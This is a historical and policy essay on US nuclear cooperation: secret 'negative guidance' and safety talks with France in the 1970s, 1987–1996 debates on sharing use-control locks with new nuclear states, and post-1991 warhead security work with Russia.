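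That November, William Rogers, the secretary of state, sent the Paris embassy the rules for the talks. His cable, *Military Relations with France* (1971), contained the text of a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to Jean Blancard, who ran French arms procurement. Foster set out in detail which procedures and systems the two sides could discuss. He excluded both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, so the American team did not need an agreement under section 144.

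The talks seem to have gone smoothly within these limits. By early 1973 the two sides had held two conferences, which Laird thought had benefited both. Ronald Spiers, who dealt with military affairs at the State Department, reported in *US – French Military Cooperation* (1973) that French safety practices had impressed the American team, which judged them comparable to its own. The Americans may have gained as much as the French, since they now had some reason to believe that France handled its weapons safely.

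The State Department also kept Britain generally informed. A 1972 cable by Holsey Handyside, *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French*, shows that it did not plan to tell the French it was doing so. A government thinking of discussing its warheads with another country might reasonably worry that the other country would inform a third without telling it.

The Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976* quotes a March 1974 note in which General John Wickham, the defense secretary's military assistant, wrote that French political authorities did not consider the safety programme "particularly valuable". Wickham was recommending a firm message to Paris because France had just refused to go along with the United States at an energy conference. The Pentagon then planned to slow the safety programme along with the missile programme. This would have been an odd way to treat a programme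 meant to prevent accidents, and it could hardly have put much pressure on a government that cared so little about it.

It is uncertain how much of this help concerned use control. Later accounts often include France among the countries that the United States helped with locks, but Laird's review and the 1975 directives refer only to "nuclear safety", not to locks. Officials used that phrase loosely, and conversations about handling warheads could easily have included ways of preventing unauthorized use. Still, the evidence that France received general safety advice is stronger than the evidence that it received help with a PAL.

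### How negative guidance worked

French leaders mainly wanted help with warheads and missiles. On 1 June 1973, at a summit in Iceland, Nixon offered President Georges Pompidou help with the French nuclear programme and said it came with no "political price". By September the two sides had provisionally agreed on six subjects, the fourth of which was "negative guidance" on nuclear warheads.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger explained the legal difficulty to his French counterpart, Robert Galley, in Washington on 24 September 1973. A memorandum by Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft (1973), includes the record of the meeting. Schlesinger read out the passage of the Atomic Energy Act on mutual defense and said the law gave the President only limited authority over warheads. He thought the Americans could "probably" give negative guidance without running into the legal issue, but called it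 "a delicate matter".

Schlesinger also mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose constraints he found "obscure". He worried that people would object if France used American help and then tested in the atmosphere. That concern falls under a different treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States promised not to encourage atmospheric tests by anyone. France had not signed it and was still testing above ground.

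Galley said that France would not be asking how to design a warhead if it had never designed one. Its scientists had three possible approaches and wanted help choosing the right one. In return for "negative advice", they would show the Americans all their atomic data.

Such a conversation might go like this invented example, which concerns the handling of codes rather than warheads. Suppose French officers have locked their bombs and are deciding how the codes should reach an air base in wartime. They could send couriers, send coded radio messages, or keep sealed envelopes at the base. They explain these plans to an American who has run such a system for ten years but isn't allowed to describe it. The American says he wouldn't spend more time on the couriers, says nothing about the radio messages, and asks whether the French have ever tried the envelopes in an exercise.

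The French will now drop the couriers, suspect that the envelopes cause some practical trouble, and probably invest in radio, even though the American has not described any American procedure. They may have saved two years of trials. The American has also learned how French bases work and which system France is likely to adopt.

Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who revealed the method in 1989, compared it to the game of twenty questions, in which each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities. With three approaches to choose from, France would need only two answers. Even a one-word answer might be valuable, because an approach that fails can take years of work and several nuclear tests. Galley said openly that France wanted American help to avoid false starts.

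The legal case for negative guidance was that the French supplied all the data. An American who shook his head at a French drawing handed over no document and described no American weapon. The case against it was that he knew the drawing was wrong only because of American research and tests. Restricted Data covers information about weapon design in general, which includes a statement that a design will not work, however brief. The argument that nothing changed hands also grew weaker as the guidance became more useful, and the French wanted useful guidance.

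Officials at the time had similar doubts. According to Scowcroft, the Pentagon was reluctant to go ahead on warheads without a formal presidential decision. In 1975 Kissinger told President Ford in *Cooperation Programs with the French* that the United States could not help with weapon design without a formal programme of cooperation, which Congress would have to approve. He did not suggest that short answers would avoid this requirement.

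An episode later that year shows how little the Americans would have had to say to help France. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French materials for re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, and wanted to expose them to radiation in an American nuclear test. Its lawyers saw no conflict with the Atomic Energy Act or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the White House was not sure the Act allowed it. In *Cooperation with France*, Jan Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised Kissinger to let the test go ahead on condition that nobody told the French even that it had happened. They warned that this would be hard to enforce, because France needed only "a simple confirmation" that the materials were acceptable, and an "overenthusiastic" official might provide one.

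### What France gained, and how far the records support Ullman

Ullman's *Foreign Policy* article, "The Covert French Connection", relied on interviews with former officials. Ullman reported that the Nixon administration began a secret programme in 1973 to share information on missiles, nuclear weapons technology and safety with France, and that the programme continued under Ford and afterwards. He also claimed that American officials got around the atomic energy laws by using negative guidance to help France perfect its warheads.

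The documents support much of this, but show that the programme started in 1970 and 1971, not 1973. They also show that "negative guidance" was the officials' own term and that senior people on both sides meant it to cover warheads. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear analyst, concluded in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that the American papers confirm the procedure. He noted that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who succeeded Pompidou as president, had mentioned it in his memoirs in 1991.

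There is much less evidence that the Americans gave such guidance on warheads in the period these papers cover. A White House memorandum of 24 September 1973, published by the Wilson Center, describes an agreement to begin in mid-October with the trigger of the French warhead. But the Americans postponed the October meeting, and Schlesinger did not plan to go further without word from Kissinger. In March 1974 John Walsh, the Pentagon official who took notes at Galley's meeting, reported in *Missile Cooperation With France* that nobody had yet acted on any of the six new subjects.

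The programme revived after Ford met Giscard in December 1974, but the rules on warheads stayed strict. Kissinger wanted to "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage", and Schlesinger agreed to resume cooperation while repeating that talks about warheads raised legal problems. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, Kissinger extended the safety talks to underground testing, partly to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. American officials could now share information classified up to Secret, but still no Restricted Data, and had to assure the congressional committee of this. Ford also refused to let France test its nuclear devices in the United States.

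The American government does not seem to have rushed to perfect French warheads. Giscard complained to Ford that August that the missile talks were going very slowly, and asked for negative guidance on submarines and on missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Kissinger admitted there had been "footdragging". Donald Rumsfeld, who replaced Schlesinger in November, ordered a review of the whole programme, and the talks stopped until French complaints to the White House restarted them, as one of Rumsfeld's officials recorded in *French Connection*.

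However, the written record may be misleading. Galley had promised Schlesinger that there would be "no written trace" of the help to France, and Schlesinger had said that the Americans would keep only one file, in Wickham's office. If a weapons scientist gave a French colleague a useful answer over lunch, no memorandum would mention it. Walsh's report is harder to dismiss, because he was writing secretly to his own superior and had little reason to pretend that nothing had happened. But he could report only on the period up to March 1974, and Ullman's sources described a programme that continued for years afterwards.

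The missile programme brought the clearest benefits. Laird wrote that it had saved the French "appreciable time and money", though he was reporting its achievements to the President and may have been generous. There is no comparable estimate for warheads. William Burr, the National Security Archive historian who collected the documents, told Agence France-Presse that the overall benefit to France was unclear because French files remain closed. In the agency's report, published by DefenceTalk as *US secretly helped French nuclear program*, he added that the French kept asking for more, which suggests that they found the help worth having. Until those files open, the main evidence that Americans advised on French warheads is what former officials told Ullman and what Giscard wrote in his memoirs.

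## Arguments for and against helping other arsenals, 1987 to 1996

American officials argued mostly in private about whether to help the Soviet Union and France. A fuller public debate began in 1987, when Dan Caldwell, an American political scientist, proposed in the journal *Survival* that the United States share PALs with other nuclear-armed states.

Caldwell worried about coups. In April 1961 French generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle while France had a nuclear device in the Algerian desert, ready to test. Caldwell, who dates the revolt to 1960, writes that the government ordered the device set off so that the generals could not seize it. In 1971 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, died while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao Zedong, and the affair reportedly made Chinese leaders wonder how well they controlled the armed forces. Guards offer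 little protection against generals and ministers, whose orders they may follow. A code held elsewhere might stop such people, at least for a while.

In the same year, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver traced how American PALs had evolved in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*. That history mattered to Caldwell's proposal because sharing an early lock is very different from sharing a modern one. Caldwell made the case again in 1989, in a chapter with the physicist Peter Zimmerman that presented PALs as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

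The obvious candidates for help in 1987 were established powers such as France and China. James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who had negotiated with the French, had already raised the harder case of new nuclear states in 1985, asking, "What happens when Swaziland gets the bomb?" By the early 1990s his question was easier to take seriously, because India and Pakistan could probably assemble nuclear weapons at short notice, North Korea seemed close to having one, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had left warheads in four countries.

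Outsiders knew little about how these countries would control such weapons. Feaver wrote in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) that reliable data were scarce, and offered a general framework for working out what new nuclear states would probably do. People who argued about helping new arsenals therefore reasoned largely from American experience and general views about how governments behave. Arceneaux found in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* (2021) that scholars had paid the subject little attention since the 1990s, and that the frameworks Feaver and Scott Sagan developed then were still the most direct attempts to explain it.

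In 1993 two analysts examined assistance to new nuclear states. Steven Miller of Harvard warned that most technical help would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Gregory Giles thought the treaty left more room. Congress had meanwhile told the military's colleges to study proliferation. One result was *Safety, Security, and Stability* (Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues, 1995), by seven officers at the Air Command and Staff College in Alabama, which urged the United States to help India, Pakistan and Israel. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), by four officers on a fellowship at Harvard, was more cautious. It said help might be the best option at some time "in the distant future", and did not insist that it suited any state that had nuclear weapons in 1996.

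### The case for helping

Supporters of help reasoned that some states had nuclear weapons and would not give them up soon. Frketic and colleagues compared helping such a state with Washington's other options. Economic sanctions would not prevent an unauthorized explosion, and they might strain the country's budget and leave less money for guards. A military attack might itself cause a nuclear explosion, by accident or in retaliation. Doing nothing would leave the new nuclear state to learn from its own mistakes.

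The American record suggested that learning this way was dangerous. In 1980 a workman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket wrench, which punctured the missile and released its fuel. Eight hours later the fuel exploded and hurled a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead's safety features kept it from detonating, but Collins and colleagues doubted that a new nuclear state's warhead would do as well. They also wrote that the United States had been making nuclear weapons for 15 years before it had a programme for screening the people who handled them. A new nuclear state could copy that programme in its first year.

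They added that a nuclear accident in Arkansas would not have harmed the Soviet Union, but fallout from one in Pakistan could kill people in India. India and Pakistan therefore had a more direct interest in each other's precautions than the superpowers had.

Frketic and colleagues also cited the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation as evidence that earlier American help had worked. This is weak evidence, since China and Israel had avoided such detonations without American locks. The near-accidents are better evidence that newcomers need help, but most of them were failures of safety, which a PAL does little to improve. They therefore support sharing safe designs and handling procedures more than sharing locks.

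### Whether help rewards states that build the bomb

Opponents feared that help would reward proliferation. A government that had defied American policy for years would get American experts and equipment and some recognition as a nuclear power, and other governments considering a bomb would see this.

Frketic and colleagues replied that a government commits to the huge investment a bomb programme needs long before anyone offers to make the weapons safer. Governments build nuclear weapons because they fear their neighbours or want prestige, and none would spend billions on a bomb just to receive use-control technology.

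This argument is convincing for the state that gets the help, which has already chosen to build weapons, but less so for the next state, which will choose after seeing what happened to the last one. If Washington always helps in the end, a government can worry less about losing control of its weapons, and so has one less reason not to build them. This effect is probably small compared with that of fearing a neighbour. The recognition that comes with help could matter more, and Frketic and colleagues accepted that help should not raise the recipient's standing. That is a reason to keep help modest and quiet, with meetings between engineers and no signing ceremony, but a suspicious Congress would object to quiet help with nuclear weapons.

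Refusing help also has drawbacks. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, pointed out that denying materials to states that want the bomb makes those that build one anyway more likely to have unsafe arsenals. A government that has to smuggle parts and hide its factories cannot easily ask foreigners how to store a warhead.

The officers in both military studies hoped that help would eventually reverse proliferation rather than reward it, by giving the United States influence. Collins and colleagues noted that states afraid of sanctions denied having nuclear weapons, which made it impossible to negotiate about those weapons. Talks about safety might lead such a state to admit it had them.

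Sharing locks might give Washington some influence over another government's decision to disarm, but this conflicts with the argument that locks are too small a reward to encourage a government to build a bomb. If that is true, they are also too small to persuade one to disarm. Washington also could not easily threaten to withdraw the help, because an unlocked arsenal would endanger Americans too. And a government confident that it controls its weapons has less reason to give them up.

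Helping one state could also alarm its rivals. Frketic and colleagues expected Japan and South Korea to see help for North Korea as a hostile act, and India would be unlikely to welcome American engineers at a Pakistani weapons depot. Collins and colleagues proposed that India and Pakistan adopt a set of precautions together, with outside advice. This would remove the suspicion of favouritism, but it would also let either government block help to the other by refusing its own.

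### Whether locks encourage states to keep weapons ready

Some American officials had worried in 1962 that locks would let Soviet leaders put their missiles on alert. The objection is stronger for a small new arsenal, because its owner may be keeping the weapons in pieces. Storing the pieces separately is itself a form of use control, since a thief needs parts from several places and a mutinous officer needs the cooperation of several units. A government that trusts its new locks may decide to assemble the weapons and give up that protection.

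Collins and colleagues assessed India and Pakistan against eight nuclear security measures, including coded locks, secure storage and safe transport, and judged that both countries needed all eight. They rated only one as adequate, which was keeping warheads apart from the aircraft or missiles that would carry them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how locks could lose their value. Suppose a country keeps its weapons assembled 5% of the time, and that keeping them assembled all year would carry a 1% chance of unauthorized use. If disassembled weapons carry no risk, the yearly risk is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. Now suppose locks cut the risk from assembled weapons by 80%.

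| Situation | Time assembled | Yearly risk if always assembled | Actual yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No locks | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Locks, same habits | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Locks, weapons assembled more often | 25% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

If the country's habits stay the same, the locks remove four-fifths of the danger. If the government starts keeping its weapons assembled a quarter of the time, the benefit disappears, and if it keeps them assembled more often than that, the country is worse off than it was without locks.

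The more effective a lock is, the longer a country can keep its weapons assembled before the added risk cancels the lock's benefit, but the most effective locks are also the hardest to share. A lock that cuts the risk by half loses its benefit if the weapons are assembled for twice as long. With a lock that cuts it by 95%, the risk would return to its original level only if this country kept its weapons assembled all year.

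Including accidents makes the result worse, since a PAL does little to prevent them. Suppose that weapons assembled all year would also carry a 0.5% chance of an accidental explosion. The country's total yearly risk is then 0.075% before it receives locks, and 0.175% with locks and weapons assembled a quarter of the time. Locks no longer reduce the total risk once weapons are assembled more than about 11% of the time. A government that shares locks therefore has good reason to share safety advice too.

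Supporters of sharing can accept this arithmetic but deny that the locks cause the change in habits. Governments assemble nuclear weapons mainly because they fear attack. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3?*, an essay on nuclear command, control and communications, notes that some states need their weapons to work in the worst circumstances and may change their control arrangements as a crisis develops. If the country in the example would assemble its weapons a quarter of the time with or without locks, locks would cut its yearly risk of unauthorized use from 0.25% to 0.05%.

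So the dispute is about what a particular government would do without locks, and in the 1990s outsiders could only guess. The two military studies described Israel differently. Frketic and colleagues reported strong evidence that Israel, like India, kept its weapons in component parts. Collins and colleagues, writing a year earlier, thought Israel had to keep its weapons fairly ready because the country is small and an attack could come quickly. They recommended coded locks instead of separate storage, which might tempt an enemy to strike the storage sites first. Locks would have had almost no downside if Israel's weapons were already assembled, but they might have encouraged Israel to assemble weapons it kept in pieces.

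The United States could offer locks on condition that the recipient keeps its weapons apart. But it would need to know where the weapons are to check this, and few governments would agree to that.

### Whether voters would accept it

Frketic and colleagues regarded domestic support as the first obstacle to any programme. American voters would see nuclear secrets going to a country that their government had been condemning. The closest precedent was the Nunn-Lugar programme, created by Congress in 1991 to help secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union. Congress cut its funds in the 1995 budget, even though supporters could argue that the money would destroy an old enemy's warheads. It would be harder to win support for help that left a foreign arsenal in place and made it run better.

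One reply was that the help need not include secrets. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, had said soon after the Second World War, when American officials were considering talks with Moscow about atomic energy, that such talks need not go much beyond what was already public. Frketic and colleagues thought the United States could share the security measures they described, especially the early versions, without compromising sensitive information. That is plausible for the two-person rule and the first combination locks, but hard to believe of everything they described, which included mechanisms inside a warhead that disable it on command.

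Governments can also explain openly what they get in return. In 1995 the Clinton administration wanted to work with France on computer codes and experiments for studying ageing warheads. It insisted on making the collaboration public, which the two countries did that August, and argued that close relations would secure French support for a treaty banning nuclear tests. This was much more open than Nixon's dealings with France. However, France was an ally, and the administration could point to a treaty that many Americans wanted. If it had helped Pakistan or North Korea, the only benefit it could have claimed to voters was preventing a nuclear explosion, and nobody can show that help prevented one.

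### Information risk on both sides

The need to protect secrets makes it hard to share use-control technology even when voters don't object, because answering most questions about a lock built into a weapon also reveals something about the weapon.

A foreign engineer deciding whether such a lock is any good would ask what it prevents from working, and the answer would identify something the weapon needs. She would also ask why a thief could not bypass it, which would reveal something about how the parts fit together. If she asked whether it would still open after twenty years in storage, she would learn something about the conditions inside the weapon. An American who declined to answer some questions would still show her which subjects are sensitive, much as French scientists learned from "negative guidance" which ideas to drop. If the American refused to answer any questions, the engineer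 would have no reason to believe that the lock works.

If American weapons use a similar lock, those answers put them at risk too, and the foreign government might pass the information on or lose it to spies.

The recipient takes at least as great a risk. Foreign engineers who help fit a lock will learn about the warhead, and their visits may show how many warheads there are and where the country keeps them. An enemy could use this information to plan an attack. Collins and colleagues listed access to such information among the benefits for the United States, writing that help might give Americans access to the numbers of weapons, their explosive power and the range of the missiles, which "may remain a mystery" otherwise. The Air Force released their paper to the public, so an Indian or Pakistani officer who suspected American safety experts of spying could have quoted it.

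Frketic and colleagues also expected an unfriendly recipient to fear that the United States would gain enough control over the recipient's weapons to prevent their use. The fear is reasonable, because a dishonest supplier could design the lock to stay shut permanently after receiving a secret signal. Repeated testing could not rule this out, since the lock would open normally until the signal was sent.

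Taking the lock apart would be a better check, but the supplier may have sealed it to protect American secrets. The more carefully the supplier seals it, the less reason the recipient has to trust it. Even an entirely honest supplier would probably have to either hand over full drawings, which exposes its own technology, or ask a foreign government to trust its country's survival to a device it cannot inspect.

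Even a lock supplied in good faith can leave its owner unable to use its weapons. Feaver described an "always/never" problem, in which a state needs its nuclear weapons always to work when its leaders want to use them and never to work otherwise. Locks help with the second aim but make the first somewhat harder to meet. The United States could tolerate a few lock failures because it had thousands of warheads, but a country with ten warheads and a stronger neighbour may care much more about "always".

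Israel's leaders will also ask what happens if an attack kills whoever holds the codes. Collins and colleagues advised Israel to give its prime minister sole responsibility for them. In the same paper, they wanted every nuclear state to have a clear line of succession so that command would survive the loss of a leader. Israel could do both only if someone else could get the codes after the prime minister's death, and any such arrangement gives another person a way to use the weapons.

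The recipient can avoid much of the risk by building its own lock from general principles, as American officials hoped the Soviet Union would. No foreigner then sees the warhead, and no foreign component goes inside it. Alternatively, the supplier can give away the full drawings of an old lock it no longer uses, which the recipient can inspect and copy. Both methods protect secrets better than a modern sealed device would, but the recipient will probably get a weaker lock.

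### When a government should condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and his fellow political scientist Emerson Niou used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to ask when the United States should help a new nuclear state. Their model has two players, the United States and a "proliferator", a state that wants nuclear weapons. The United States can condemn the programme and hope to talk the state out of it, strike to destroy it, or give up on preventing it and assist with safety. The proliferator decides whether to arm based partly on what it expects Washington to do, so the model includes the worry that assistance would reward proliferation.

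Feaver and Niou argued that the best American choice depends on three things:

- **American preferences.** A "purist" puts stopping the spread of nuclear weapons first. A "pragmatist" is readier to live with a new arsenal and make it less dangerous.
- **The type of state.** It may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- **How far it has got.** It may not yet have a weapon, may have one but not have deployed it, may be in the middle of deploying, or may have finished.

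Given these factors, assistance should appeal most to a pragmatist dealing with a friendly or large state that has already deployed its weapons. Before a state has a weapon, condemnation may still work, and a strike on a small country may succeed. After deployment, persuasion is less likely to work, and a strike could bring nuclear retaliation. Attacking a friend is out of the question at any stage, and attacking a large country is too dangerous.

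Another invented example, much simpler than Feaver and Niou's models, shows why the stage matters. In it, an unauthorized explosion counts as a loss of 100 points. The new arsenal has a 5% chance of causing one over ten years, and American help would halve that chance, so help is worth 2.5 points. But helping also means giving up on persuading the state to disarm, and a pragmatist values its disarmament at 40 points.

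Early on, persuasion might have a 10% chance of success, which makes it worth 4 points, so the pragmatist should condemn. After full deployment the chance might be 2%, which makes persuasion worth only 0.8 points. The pragmatist should then help, as long as helping does less than 1.7 points of harm by encouraging other states. A purist who values disarmament at 200 points should still condemn, because 2% of 200 is 4, so two officials who agree on the facts could disagree about the policy because they value disarmament differently.

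Feaver and Niou gave special attention to the case of a small enemy such as North Korea, which is the hardest because all three American options are open. They treated it as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and learns from what the opponent does. Such a game can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part. North Korea would prefer the equilibrium in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has, while the United States would prefer the one in which North Korea never deploys nuclear weapons, whatever type it is. Each tries to push the other toward the equilibrium it prefers for itself.

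An early offer of help could be a mistake in this game, because it would suggest that the United States has accepted the bomb and will not attack. Even a pragmatic president would have reason to sound like a purist until North Korea had deployed its weapons. But Frketic and colleagues warned, from experience with the Nunn-Lugar programme, that such help takes years to develop and that a new threat might not leave enough time. A government that cannot be seen preparing to help will therefore probably act too late when it decides to do so.

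In the two military studies, the officers also disputed the model's premise that helping a state means conceding the goal of non-proliferation. They thought the United States could help a state lock its weapons and still ask it to give them up, just as it asks its allies for many things they refuse. If they were right, help does less damage to non-proliferation than Feaver and Niou assumed, and it becomes worthwhile earlier. But if the recipient takes help as a sign that Washington has stopped objecting to its weapons, Feaver and Niou were right that the government must choose between helping and opposing proliferation.

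Their three factors do not include the kind of help, although giving a talk about the two-person rule carries very different risks from sharing a modern lock. Later writing gives more weight to what a government can feasibly share. The factors also leave out the recipient's willingness to accept help, though a lack of Soviet interest was enough to keep American negotiators from sharing information about PALs around 1971.

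## Work with Russia on warhead security after 1991

In the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart. The August coup had failed, but Koch writes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that American leaders still doubted whether Moscow had reliable control over its nuclear weapons. They worried even more about Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were likely to become independent with nuclear warheads on their territory.

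On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons and invited Moscow to make similar ones. His *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (Bush, 1991) also proposed talks on how to store, move and dismantle warheads safely, on their physical security, and on command and control, including better protection against unauthorized use. In the 1960s American officials had only described their own precautions, but Bush was asking the Soviet Union to discuss its precautions too.

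Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October to tell him of matching cuts (History News Network, *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*, 2016). In his public statement that day, he agreed to discuss storage, transport, dismantling and nuclear safety. He also announced that the Soviet Union would put all its strategic nuclear weapons under a single operational command. Moscow would accept help looking after warheads, but it would decide for itself how to control their use. Russia kept to roughly that division for the next twenty years.

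### Equipment for the outside of the weapon

Congress was already preparing to pay for such help through the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and later called Cooperative Threat Reduction. The programme became law in December 1991. While the bill was still in Congress, Viktor Mikhailov, who soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, led a Soviet delegation to Washington. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker 2023) collects the memories of 22 Americans and Russians who took part in the work that followed. One of them, David Nokes of Sandia, recalled that Mikhailov was most interested in emergency equipment and containers for plutonium.

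The first help with warhead security that Russia accepted was a set of armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire on the trains bringing them back from the other republics. The blankets cost $3.3 million and had all arrived by June 1993, after the short-range warheads had returned to Russia. Kits to make the railcars more secure began arriving only in April 1994. The equipment was late but still useful, because longer-range warheads were leaving the other republics until 1996.

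The United States next supplied fencing for Russia's warhead storage sites. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate looked after the warheads, and its troops had long experience of guarding them (Podvig 2009, *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex*). After the two governments signed agreements in April 1995, the Pentagon bought 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing with sensors. The directorate did not want Americans to learn about its storage sites, so it shipped the fences there and put them up itself. A former Pentagon official describes this in an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

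The same official's team then raised the more delicate subject of how Russia kept count of its warheads. Each warhead travelled with a paper "passport" recording every repair and every person who had handled it, and the storage sites faxed their figures to headquarters. The directorate estimated that a complete audit would take two to three weeks, so the Russian government might have needed that long to disprove a false claim that someone had stolen a warhead.

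The Americans offered a computerized inventory and demonstrated one in Moscow in 1995, using a dummy database made from unclassified historical data. The Russians liked it but feared that the software, made by the American company Oracle, might contain a hidden way for the West to track their warheads. After weeks of negotiation, Oracle let Russian experts read its code at its California headquarters, but they could not bring electronics, pens or paper. The Pentagon also paid to shield the server rooms against eavesdropping, including by American intelligence. The Russian defence ministry then X-rayed the hardware and checked the software again.

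This avoided the problem that a recipient cannot trust a sealed lock without opening it, which the supplier may not want. It worked because Oracle's software was a commercial product, whose code contained business secrets but revealed nothing about American warheads. Letting Russians take apart a modern PAL would have been a much larger concession.

The inventory system eventually covered more than 40 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. The directorate estimated that it cut the time for a complete audit to a couple of hours. The Americans built a command centre for it in Moscow but were not allowed inside once it was finished. During the technical talks, neither side had to disclose serial numbers, passcodes, current operations or its dates for building and dismantling warheads.

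All this equipment stayed outside the weapon, and none of it could prevent a thief from using a stolen warhead.

### How the weapons scientists came to trust each other

The laboratories took a different route from the Pentagon's, one that began before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure the force of a nuclear explosion at its test site. They wanted to compare methods of checking compliance with a treaty limit on the size of underground tests.

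One method of measuring an explosion's power used a cable buried nearby. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was. Soviet scientists realized that the cable could also pick up electrical signals that might reveal something secret about the device. According to Yevgeny Avrorin, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, they at first found it hard to explain this worry without giving the secret away. The two sides solved the problem by filtering out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't require.

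This was a small-scale case of information risk, and the scientists could manage it because they knew exactly what the measurement required and could block everything else. Avrorin told Hecker that the most important result for him was the trust each side gained in the other, and that this trust shaped all the later cooperation.

Cooperation on warheads themselves began in December 1992, when Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos to discuss a storage building for nuclear material asked to talk privately about dismantling warheads. Rady Ilkaev, a leader of the weapons institute at Sarov, listed several subjects on which the two countries might consult. Paul White of Los Alamos passed this on to Washington but received no reply.

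Without waiting for an answer, Sandia set aside $1 million of its own weapons budget for work with the Russian institutes and proposed a series of meetings on general safety and security engineering that would not discuss particular weapons. Nokes remembered that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve the work and nobody was willing to forbid it. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg, where their hosts greeted them with a shout of "Colleagues!"

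Four symposia followed within a year, as the archived web history *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994* records:

- **Snezhinsk, October 1993.** More than 170 experts spent five days on ways of estimating risk and on the conditions that equipment may meet in an accident.
- **Albuquerque, October and November 1993.** Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians discussed transport and containers that can survive an accident.
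- **Sarov, February 1994.** The participants presented 60 papers on hazardous materials, and the Russians won a volleyball match.
- **Pleasanton, California, spring 1994.** The subject was the safety of high explosives.

The symposia also served as a test that both governments could watch. Rodion Voznyuk, of the institute at Snezhinsk, thought they mattered because they let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk to foreigners without breaking any rules. They also made a formal agreement easier to approve in Washington. The Russians had a draft ready in October 1993, negotiations opened in February 1994, and the two sides reached agreement after three short rounds.

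In *The Human Dimension*, Kassianova and Hecker (2023) regard personal relationships as integral to the cooperation's effectiveness. The participants' memories support this, though people who made friends abroad are likely to remember the friendships as important. Money also mattered. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, the Moscow institute that was Sandia's closest Russian counterpart, said his institute's first motives were "curiosity and materialistic interest". Even small American contracts helped Russian institutes greatly in the 1990s.

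The Russians also wanted to learn from the Americans. In 1971 Soviet officials had reportedly preferred having people watch one another to using American locks. Ilkaev said that after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, most Russian weapons specialists believed that rules and organization were not enough, and wanted technology that depended less on human behaviour. He thought the Americans were ahead in this field. Olga Vorontsova, a colleague at Sarov, added that Russia now had to consider terrorists among its own staff, a threat she called unthinkable in Soviet times.

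### What the 1994 agreement allowed

Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in Moscow on 16 December 1994. It came into force on 1 June 1995 for five years. It allowed the two governments to work together on controlling access to warheads, showing whether anyone had tampered with them, and monitoring their condition.

*Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) limits technology exchange to protecting warheads during dismantlement and protecting warheads and their components "through external means". It also allows the parties to study what the open literature reveals about warhead design and recommend what should stay unpublished. Both countries had an interest in keeping that information from everyone else.

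Everything exchanged had to be unclassified, so the American laboratories did not need a formal agreement under the Atomic Energy Act, and neither did the team that held safety talks with France. Either side could mark information as sensitive, and the other then had to keep it from outsiders. A steering committee representing the two energy agencies and the two defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus, so any one of the four could stop it.

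Vorontsova remembered that the specialists sorted information into three groups: what they could not exchange, what they could share only with the other country's specialists, and what they could share with anyone. Most of the work under the agreement fell in the middle group, which had hardly existed before. Classification rules normally separate secret information from public information, but engineers who want to discuss how to protect a warhead need a category in between.

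Work under the agreement was still slow on the subject that Ilkaev had first raised. The laboratories held their first formal exchange on the safety of dismantling warheads in June 2000, more than seven years after the conversation at Los Alamos. American specialists described a solvent for removing explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead, and the Russians said the United States had "given us a gift". John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, found the Russian paperwork as bad as his own and left confident that the Russians' procedures were equally rigorous.

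### The TOBOS project

The project that came closest to use control involved monitoring warheads in their containers. It was based on a concept that Sandia and VNIIA began developing in 1998. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility* (Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets) describes the mock storage site that VNIIA opened in southern Moscow in December 1999 to test the concept.

In the demonstration, a truck brought a container to the site and a crane unloaded it. Staff checked the contents, attached a monitoring device to the container and entered it in the inventory. They then moved it into a vault, where the device sent regular signals confirming that the container was still there and secure. The signals went to an alarm station on the site and to VNIIA's main laboratory, about 15 kilometres away. With such a system, a commander would no longer have to rely on a guard's word that nobody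 had touched a warhead since the last inspection.

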